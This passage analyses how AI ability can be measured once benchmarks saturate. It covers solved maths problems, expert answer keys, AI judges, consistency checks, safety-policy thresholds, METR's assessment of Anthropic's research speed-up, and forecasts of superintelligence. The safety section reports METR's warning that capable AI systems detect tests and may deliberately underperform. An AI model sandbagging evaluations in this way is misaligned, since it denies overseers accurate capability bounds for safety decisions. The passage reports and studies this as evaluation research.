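A problem's age doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty, because a question can stay open for fifty years if nobody is interested in it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved as obscure and forgotten by mathematicians until Bloom's catalogue drew attention to them. Some needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Others, including the unit distance conjecture, had been the subject of numerous papers.

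Expert opinion is better than age, but it can change after a solution appears. The first problem that AI solved in Epoch AI's open-problems collection was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. They had tried several times to prove it and failed. Brian had rated it "moderately interesting" and expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it decided, in hindsight, that the problem wasn't notable enough. That may be fair, but a collection that drops problems after AI solves them will make AI look less capable.

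Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were also far off. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was in the 2040s in July and around 2035 just before Alpöge announced a solution. Many forecasters don't update their predictions regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but hardly 2026. Within days of the announcement, the chance on a betting market that P versus NP, a central problem in computer science, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction. If one proof can change the estimate for another problem that much, neither the old estimate nor the new one is a good measure of that problem's difficulty.

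It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution came from the AI. Alpöge chose the general approach to the Riemann hypothesis and found the simpler case on which the argument is modelled. Claude did much of the later work, in an area where Alpöge admits having little expertise. The proof is strong evidence of what the two could do together, but nobody knows whether Claude would have found it with a less able partner or alone.

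Epoch AI used to count a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked autonomously. In September 2026, it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people had solved by actively directing an AI whose contribution was essential. The boundary is still unclear. For one problem about symmetry groups, one of the people who solved it said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions.

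People can influence the result by choosing which attempt to submit. For some answers in OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, from First Proof's first round, staff picked the best of a few attempts. A mathematician who recognises the one good proof among several bad ones has made an important contribution, even without writing any of it.

### When the experts are wrong

Experts can sometimes find and correct the mistakes in their own answer keys, as Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *TheoPhysEval*, a test of theoretical physics.

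The researchers collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone from a neighbouring field much longer. Many were variations on published work, such as repeating a five-dimensional black hole calculation in four dimensions. The answers were numbers that would be hard to guess. Each AI system attempted every problem once with internet access and once without, and had up to eight hours for most problems.

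| AI system | Correct with internet | Correct without internet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's 49 correct answers cost $116 in total. It first appeared to have fewer correct answers, because several didn't match the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked those solutions, they found subtle errors, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's answer in every such case.

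This is good evidence that Astra can be more accurate than a specialist at this kind of calculation. But the answer key may still contain errors, because the experts had no such reason to recheck a solution that matched Astra's. If Astra and an expert made the same mistake, Astra's answer would still count as correct.

The test can hardly measure any ability beyond Astra's, because Astra missed only one problem when it had internet access. That problem was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other system solved it either. Chandra and colleagues say the solution involves some play on the question's wording.

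The experts could correct their answers because they could redo the calculation and see where it went wrong. In Manheim's example of a cancer that no human can see on a scan, doctors would learn nothing new from a second look. Suppose doctors mark 100 of 1,000 scans as cancer, but ten other patients have cancers too faint for them to see. An AI system that always agrees with the doctors scores 100 percent, while a better one that also finds the ten hidden cancers scores 99 percent, so a hospital that trusts the test will choose the worse system. If a follow-up a year later reveals the ten cancers, the better system's score rises to 100 percent and the other's falls to 99 percent.

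### Can judges recognise work better than their own?

Many answers have no numerical result or formal proof, so people have to read them to check them. First Proof uses this method for research mathematics. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but whose solutions they haven't published, so the organisers know that each one is solvable. In June 2026, Abouzaid and Srivastava published the human solutions, AI solutions and referees' reports for ten such problems in *First Proof Second Batch*.

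In October, thirty experts met for two days to grade anonymous solutions to a third batch of ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. ProofCouncil, a program that calls the model many times and checks its work, solved nine. Each solved two more than in the previous batch. With only ten problems per batch, a rise from five to seven is less than one standard error, and the new problems may have been easier or harder than the old ones.

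The experts also graded citations and writing. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and even ProofCouncil got negative marks for the writing in a third of its responses. Poor writing makes it harder to judge whether the mathematics is right. Reviewers coped with it here, but these problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, and nobody could grade the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way.

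AI judges are much cheaper, but their scores can be too high. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges with human experts on university-level mathematical proofs. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, gave scores up to 0.36 higher on average than the experts did. In graph theory, the experts gave GPT-5 Pro an average of 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 0.50, so the judge's error could be larger than the difference between two leading models.

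A judge who adds the same amount to every score still ranks the systems correctly. It is worse if the judge is generous only to certain mistakes, such as a confident argument with a missing step, because a system could then move up the ranking by making more of them. A better judge would help, but the best available AI judge may be the system people want to test.

There is little evidence on judges who are much weaker than the system they are judging. The First Proof graders had human solutions available, and university-level proofs are within mathematicians' abilities. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* recognised answers better than their own, but only after a disagreement showed them where to look. Judging whether a question is worth asking is even harder. Chandra and colleagues think that current AI systems have poor taste in research problems, but say that they can't quantify this impression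 and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

### Looking for contradictions

Judges who can't tell which answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage, a judge with no idea how good Argentina is can tell that at least one forecast is wrong, because a team has to get through the group stage to win.

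Fluri and colleagues turned this into a general method. They look for a relation P between several questions that guarantees a relation Q between the true answers:

P(question 1, question 2, ...) ⇒ Q(answer 1, answer 2, ...)

In the football example, P is that a team must get through the group stage to win the tournament, and Q is that the team's probability of getting through the group stage is at least as high as its probability of winning the tournament. If P holds and a system's answers violate Q, the system has made a mistake.

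Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, rates equivalent positions consistently. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. In a position from a real master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0 percent.

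A deliberate search finds more of these contradictions than random sampling does. Fluri and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse, and it found up to nine times as many. This kind of search will probably become necessary as systems improve and contradictions become rarer.

Counting an engine's contradictions doesn't require a human answer key, so it can show that the engine is improving even above human level. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, its contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If the trend is regular, searching ten times as many would reduce them by a factor of about 3 to 8. But the count may not show which of two engines is stronger, because the researchers found that differences in consistency between engines of different designs don't necessarily match differences in playing strength.

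The method also works on systems that aren't superhuman. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for probabilities of future events and counted serious contradictions. The negation check compares the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. The paraphrasing check asks the same question in different words, and the Bayes' rule check tests whether probabilities such as "A if B" and "B if A" are consistent. In the last column, GPT-4 was told to consider each question together with its opposite.

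| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was more consistent than its predecessor on all three checks. The special instructions helped with negation, but results on the other checks did not improve and may have worsened slightly. A developer could therefore train a system to pass a particular check without making it more consistent in general.

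Consistency also doesn't prove skill. A forecaster who answers "50 percent" to every question passes all three of these checks without knowing anything about the questions. When GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions, it contradicted itself in only 78 of 1,560 cases, by refusing a defendant bail but granting it when the same defendant had a worse criminal record. The researchers suspect that it was so consistent because it had only a few facts about each defendant and could apply simple rules, which weren't necessarily right.

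Marro and colleagues proposed a related method in 2026 that looks for mistakes inside a single answer. Other AI systems criticise the answer, and it counts as correct if none of them can convincingly show an error. A person only has to settle the disputed step, without understanding the whole solution. This could help people judge answers they could not judge alone, but only if the critics can find the mistake and reduce it to a step a person can follow.

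## What do safety decisions rest on once the tests are full?

Developers use benchmarks to decide on safety precautions as well as to compare models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies that call for stronger precautions once a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or doing AI research without people. To show that a model doesn't need those precautions yet, a developer has to put an upper bound on its ability, a level the model very probably doesn't exceed. Developers used to get this bound from low scores on hard tests.

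Suppose making a weapon takes dozens of laboratory steps that often go wrong, and a model solves only 5 percent of troubleshooting problems on a test. It probably can't guide a novice through the whole process. A model that solves 95 percent may not be able to either, since real laboratories are messier than written questions, but evaluators can no longer use the test to rule out the possibility.

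A low score is also reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. METR warns that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and that capable ones may deliberately underperform, so it is improving its tools for catching this.

For a safety argument, the top of the uncertainty range matters more than the middle. The estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, but the top of the range was at least 60 hours. A cautious developer would have to assume that the model could do tasks that take a person more than a working week.

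Harder tests could restore the upper bound for a while. If METR added 50 tasks of 32 hours each, having two people complete every task would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. This would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, but specialists who can do such tasks may charge several hundred dollars an hour, which could raise the cost above $1 million. Writing the tasks and paying for failed attempts would cost extra.

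Even with enough money, tests take time to build. At the rate METR measured, time horizons more than triple in eight months, so a test that takes that long to build may be nearly full when it is ready. If this pace continues, by mid-2027 there may well be no benchmark from 2026 or earlier that can rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models.

Developers and outside researchers have tried several substitutes.

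| Substitute | What it can detect | Time needed | Whose judgment it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Whether employees think the model could do their work | Days | The developer's employees |
| Controlled trial | How much AI help changes what people achieve | Months | Mostly the people who design the trial |
| Outside assessment | Patterns in data that the developer keeps private | 11 weeks for METR at Anthropic | The assessors, and the developer that controls what they can publish |

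### Asking the staff

Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability in early 2026. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The answer was no, and Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for stronger precautions.

Sixteen people are a small sample. Even if all 16 said no, as many as 17 percent of Anthropic's researchers could have disagreed. A bigger survey would fix that problem, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the staff share.

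METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that relied on this survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing of the survey and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job alone.

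METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. Much of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it couldn't have informed the release decision. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report also drew on private test results and internal monitoring, which left the public with little to check.

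Another problem with productivity surveys is that people may mean different things by the same number. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from its model Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this literally to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It considers a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who writes code four times faster could honestly report "4x" but fall far short of that definition.

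### Trials of people working with AI

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly decide who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results, so they don't have to rely on people's impressions. METR ran such a trial and found that early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source programmers, although people tend to think AI speeds them up.

METR's follow-up suggested that newer models do speed programmers up, but by then the method had become unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work much faster. Suppose AI makes half of a programmer's tasks 20 percent faster and the other half five times faster. If the programmer submits only the first half, the study will show a gain of 20 percent, even though AI would make the work as a whole go almost twice as fast.

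Many programmers also run several AI agents at once. If four two-hour tasks run side by side, timing them separately gives a total of eight hours, even though all four finish in two.

Trials could also test whether AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, but they would need many participants to rule out a modest effect. If 20 percent of people succeed without AI and 30 percent with it, a trial with 75 people in each group will usually fail to detect the difference. The trial would need about 140 people in each group for the expected gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. Recruiting and training that many people takes months, and developers may have released a stronger model by the time the results are in.

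Trials also test the person and the AI together. A novice may ignore good advice or carry it out badly, so a trial could show little benefit from a model with far more knowledge than any expert. Such a result is useful evidence of what novices can do with the model today, but a poor upper bound on what the model could do with a skilled user or on its own.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

The third option is to let outsiders examine what the developer keeps private. METR saw unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In 2026 it went much further and studied the speed of the company's research.

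According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

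METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

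The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

That judgment deserves some weight. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used Anthropic's models for free, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. But Anthropic controls METR's future access, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect it. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable.

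### A threshold that depends on speed

METR's estimate matters because Anthropic changed what its policy measures. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when overall progress is at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

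In August, Anthropic said that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in that conclusion than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). In a private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and considered it plausible that it had already passed that level, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

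The available measurements can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. The confidence interval around METR's later estimate extends well above and below the threshold, so whether to treat it as crossed depends mostly on how cautious one wants to be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic later said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, thinks it has already been met.

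More recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, also estimate the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives figures of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from one for a Haiku model. Outside forecasts would have been a poor substitute here, because Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

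A speed threshold gives a late warning, because it takes months of results to tell whether progress has accelerated, and the company will have been using the models responsible for it during those months.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration but calls this very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80 percent figure.

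In a comment on the assessment, nostalgebraist offers another explanation (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, and this may simply be the same benefit from reasoning training, arriving a year later.

This is a serious objection, because AI agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's doubling. METR's point about compute doesn't answer it, since a company can get more out of reasoning training without increasing its total compute any faster. The objection could also be partly right, if reasoning training started the acceleration and AI assistance has kept it going. The redacted material probably includes the evidence that could settle this.

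The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the chart and finds that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well. METR's line rises 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A one-time jump of 14 points on top of the old rate would also give 29 points in one year, but the next year's gain would fall back to 15. METR rejects a jump as the whole explanation, but if a jump explains even part of the gain, the lasting acceleration is smaller.

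If AI really did double the speed of progress, it must have made researchers' work faster by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates how much in three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
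3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner at the faster pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times to allow for this.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models. Cotra finds this a surprisingly good match with the calculation, but the match is weak confirmation. If researchers' work mattered twice as much as experiments, the second step would give a gain of about three to five times instead. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is the point in dispute.

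### Speed doesn't show how far

Even a perfect measurement of the speed-up wouldn't show how far AI is above or below the best human researchers. A rise of 29 points in a year is equally consistent with models ending the year slightly worse than those researchers or far better. The index has no reliable human reference point at that level, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

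AI can speed up research without being superhuman. METR reports that AI still can't make major advances on its own in the work that matters most for training models, although researchers saw "signs of life" there. Thousands of fast copies that write code and run routine experiments could double the pace of research while the best people still make the important decisions.

A large gain in ability could also have little effect on the speed of progress. If a model began to choose experiments better than any person, but each experiment still took a month on all the available chips, the number of experiments would stay the same. Progress would speed up only as much as the better choices improved the results, and the effect might take several months to appear in benchmark scores.

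## Can trends from below the human ceiling be extended above it?

Forecasters have no measurements of AI ability beyond that of the best human researchers, so they extend a trend from the range where tests still work. Greenblatt, for example, forecasts the first year after AI fully automates AI research, which he defines as the point where a company could remove all but five or ten of its researchers and soon be less than 5 percent slower. He guesses that AI systems would then be about as good as the 10th-best human AI researcher, and about as good as the 100th-best person in similar professions.

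In a profession of 2 million people, the 100th best is 3.9 standard deviations (SDs) above the median. Greenblatt expects the automated researchers to gain six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute in that year by inventing better algorithms. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, that adds 7.2 SDs, so an AI that starts the year level with the 100th best person would end it about 11 SDs above the median, compared with about 5 for the best human. The estimate of 1.2 SDs per OOM is based mostly on exams and contests that AI systems took while some people could still beat them.

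Greenblatt gets a similar answer without using compute. He puts the gap between a median employee at an AI company and its best few researchers at about 3 SDs. If AI takes two years to cross that gap, and the first year of automated research brings five years of progress at the old pace, AI gains 7.5 SDs in that year. The agreement is weak evidence because the inputs are guesses. If AI instead crossed the gap in one year while it was already tripling the pace of research, the crossing would count as three years at the old pace, and the same five years of progress would add only 5 SDs.

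### Two rules that agree at first

Greenblatt's alternative is the rank rule, under which each OOM improves a system's rank 20-fold. For a system at the 93rd percentile, about 134,000th out of 2 million, the first OOM has almost the same effect as adding 1.2 SDs: the system rises to about 6,700th under the rank rule and 6,900th under the SD rule. A second OOM takes it to about 330th under the rank rule and 100th under the SD rule. Those two results would be hard to tell apart even by testing 20,000 professionals, since about three of them would be ahead of the system under the rank rule and about one under the SD rule.

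The rules diverge from there. The table starts at 100th place. Once a system is better than everyone alive, applying the rank rule requires imagining other Earths, each with its own 2 million professionals.

| OOMs added | Position by the rank rule | SDs above the median, rank rule | SDs above the median, SD rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100th | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 5th | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 2 | Best on 4 Earths | 5.2 | 6.3 |
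| 3 | Best on 80 Earths | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 4 | Best on 1,600 Earths | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| 5 | Best on 32,000 Earths | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 6 | Best on 640,000 Earths | 7.1 | 11.1 |

The difference comes from the shape of the bell curve. Far above the median, the share of people more than z SDs above it is roughly proportional to exp(−z²/2). Dividing that share by 20 adds a nearly constant amount to z², a little under 6, so each further division raises z by less. Under the rank rule, the first OOM adds 0.7 SDs and the sixth only 0.4. To find a person 11.1 SDs above the median, we would have to search about 7 × 10^21 Earths.

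Greenblatt prefers the SD rule overall. He suspects that the rank rule is more accurate near the level of top humans, because AI has historically crossed that range more slowly than the SD rule predicts, but that it predicts too little improvement above that level. In Go, for example, he guesses that the best program anyone could now build would be 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where programs overtook people, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. At 3 OOMs, the rank rule predicts a program only as good as the best player from 8,000 Earths, which does look too low. At 8 OOMs, it predicts one as good as the best player from 26 billion Earths, so his objection no longer holds.

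### How much depends on the slope

The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the best humans are at 5 SDs, that threshold is 15 SDs, and Greenblatt's AI would still be 4 SDs short of it after its first year. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which would be 5 SDs. Two forecasts of "superintelligence" can therefore refer to ability levels 10 SDs apart.

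The number of SDs per OOM, or the slope, makes just as much difference. The table again starts from 100th place.

| SDs per OOM | SDs above the median after six OOMs | OOMs needed to reach 15 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 18.5 |
| 1.2 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 21.9 | 3.7 |

The rough estimates from exams, contests, games and brain size include values near all three slopes. The lowest slope gives almost the same result as the rank rule, while the highest passes the AI Futures Project's threshold well before the year ends.

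The AI Futures Model, which the project published in December 2025, applies a slope to how research taste grows with effective compute. Research taste is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the model adds 3 SDs of taste for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If effective compute was growing by 1 to 1.2 OOMs a year, that is 2.5 to 3 SDs per OOM, at least twice Greenblatt's figure of 1.2. Some of each OOM in Greenblatt's forecast goes into running more and faster copies, but he thinks putting all of it into ability would only raise his figure to 1.3 or 1.4.

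In this model the slope also determines how fast the orders of magnitude arrive. AI with better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, and that progress produces AI with still better taste. But ideas get harder to find, so each step needs more research than the last.

Some invented numbers show how the two forces compete. Suppose each doubling of effective compute takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, each SD of taste doubles what researchers get out of their experiments, and the supply of chips stays fixed. A doubling is 0.3 OOMs, so at 1.2 SDs per OOM it adds 0.36 SDs of taste, which makes research 1.28 times as productive. The next doubling then takes 1.5/1.28, or 1.17 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings (3 OOMs) take the following times.

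| SDs per OOM | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.32 times | 48 months |
| 1.2 | 1.17 times | 22 months |
| 3 | 0.80 times | 4.5 months |

With these numbers, the tipping point is a slope of about 1.9 SDs per OOM. Progress keeps accelerating through better taste alone if the slope is steeper than that, and otherwise gradually slows unless the company buys more chips. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity. A forecaster who is unsure whether the slope is 1.5 or 2.5 therefore doesn't know whether progress will speed up or slow down.

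The real model has many more parts, and its results vary just as widely. Some simulations go from an AI that matches the best human researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades. With Lifland's settings, the December version gave a 26 percent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 43 percent in under three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy.

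In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the fastest simulations less likely by adding the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. In the example with 3 SDs per OOM, the tenth doubling takes only four days, and a company probably couldn't train its leading model that quickly.

ronbodkin's version of the model shows what happens when only part of the slope changes. It splits research taste into two skills. "Transfer" is finding improvements in small experiments that still work at full scale, and "validity" is judging whether an improvement in the measurements makes the model better at what people want from it. Transfer keeps the 3 SDs a year, but validity gets only 0.5, because there is no quick way to check it. This moves the date when AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything from June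 2027 to February 2029. The 0.5 is an assumption, but so is the 3.

### Reasons to continue the line

The smoothest trend in AI is the fall in training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The Chinchilla study from 2022 fitted it with this formula:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, A and B are constants, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. If developers increase N and D in the right proportion, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the avoidable loss. Nothing in the formula corresponds to human level. The range of human ability depends on things like skull size and lifespan, so there is no obvious reason for a learning algorithm to slow down at human level, and chess and Go programs didn't.

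A smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee steady gains in ability, because a 30 percent cut in loss could add 1.2 SDs of ability at one level and 0.3 at another. Although the training text comes mostly from people, a model that predicted it perfectly wouldn't necessarily be limited to imitating them, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A scientist copies a column of results from an instrument, but a model that predicts the same column has to work out what the instrument would show.

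Forecasters have also often been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. In March, Cotra raised her prediction to over 100 hours. Even METR's fast trend, which doubles every 131 days, would reach only about 60 hours by December, so the new prediction assumed that progress would speed up further. Cotra also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check this prediction.

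Greenblatt made a similar mistake. He had expected time horizons on very large, easily checked software tasks to be about four times those on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the ratio at about 20 and calls more than 100 plausible. The AI Futures Project was also surprised, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

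The record looks less one-sided when the project's earlier forecasts are included. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, the project's April 2025 scenario. They later revised that figure to 75 percent. In December 2025, the project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

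These errors are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that progress is about to stop. But they are little evidence of how fast AI will improve beyond the best humans, because they all concern how quickly it moves through the range where people can still measure it.

### Where the line could bend

The most basic objection is that human variation has no meaning far outside its range. An SD describes how people differ, and no possible person is 11 SDs above the median. Greenblatt's answer is to treat SDs as a measure of whatever makes one person better than another, and to assume that compute can keep increasing it after biology can't. This makes the calculation coherent, but the figure of 11 SDs then comes only from the formula, and we can't see what it means by watching people at both levels, as we can with 2 SDs.

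AI abilities are very uneven, so an AI could also be 11 standard deviations above the median at designing experiments but 2 below it at noticing that an experiment is pointless.

More ability may also bring smaller benefits. In some fields, an AI 6 SDs better than the best person might get only slightly better results, because that person already does nearly everything that can help. Greenblatt replies that the best researchers at AI companies seem to achieve far more than the median ones with the same compute. If the benefits are still large between 2 SDs and 5, they probably don't vanish at 5.1. He accepts that they could shrink soon afterwards, and that this might not be predictable from the human range. An AI that hits a limit in one field may also reach the same goal another way, for example by using better software to solve a problem where chemistry brings poor returns.

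Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. This is the most direct evidence available, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and it covers only AI systems that still can't replace the company's best researchers.

The need for human data and human marking could be a tighter limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. An AI could become the best AI researcher and still have to wait for data from medicine, business or engineering before it could outperform the experts in those fields. Tadepalli finds this plausible but doesn't claim to have settled it. A believer in a fast takeoff can reply that such an AI would invent ways to learn from less data. For work like mathematics and programming,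 which a computer can mark, it may hardly need people. Patel changed his forecast partly because AI has progressed so quickly on such work.

That reply is persuasive for AI research where an experiment returns a number within hours, but much weaker for work whose results take years to appear. Real office work is somewhere in between, and benchmark trends have already overestimated progress there. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. The gap between predicted and actual time horizons was therefore widening well before AI reached the level of the best professionals.

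Finally, the lower part of a curve doesn't determine the upper part. Greenblatt's two rules are nearly identical for one order of magnitude after the 93rd percentile, yet they end up 4 SDs apart. The programming contest results behind his estimate run from 0.3 to 2.9 SDs above the median, and he forecasts another 7 SDs. Many curves would fit those data equally well, including some that level off at 5 SDs and some that rise sharply.

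Extending a trend in a straight line is a sensible default for the next step or two. The AI Futures Project thinks extrapolated trends have a better record than intuition alone, even though trends sometimes break. That argument gets weaker the further the extrapolation goes, and most takeoff forecasts extrapolate over a longer range than the data cover.

Forecasters also have to decide where on the trend line a milestone lies. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought an AI would need to fully automate coding. He lowered it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that the time horizon was doubling every four months, so this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, the project preferred another measure, partly because it wasn't clear that any finite time horizon would be long enough.

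Its preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation needs an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. If full automation needs an uplift of 32 instead, the date is only three or four months later. The forecast for automated coding is therefore fairly robust to the choice of threshold, but that milestone is at about the level of a company's own programmers, and nobody knows what uplift would indicate superintelligence.

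### Superintelligence within a year?
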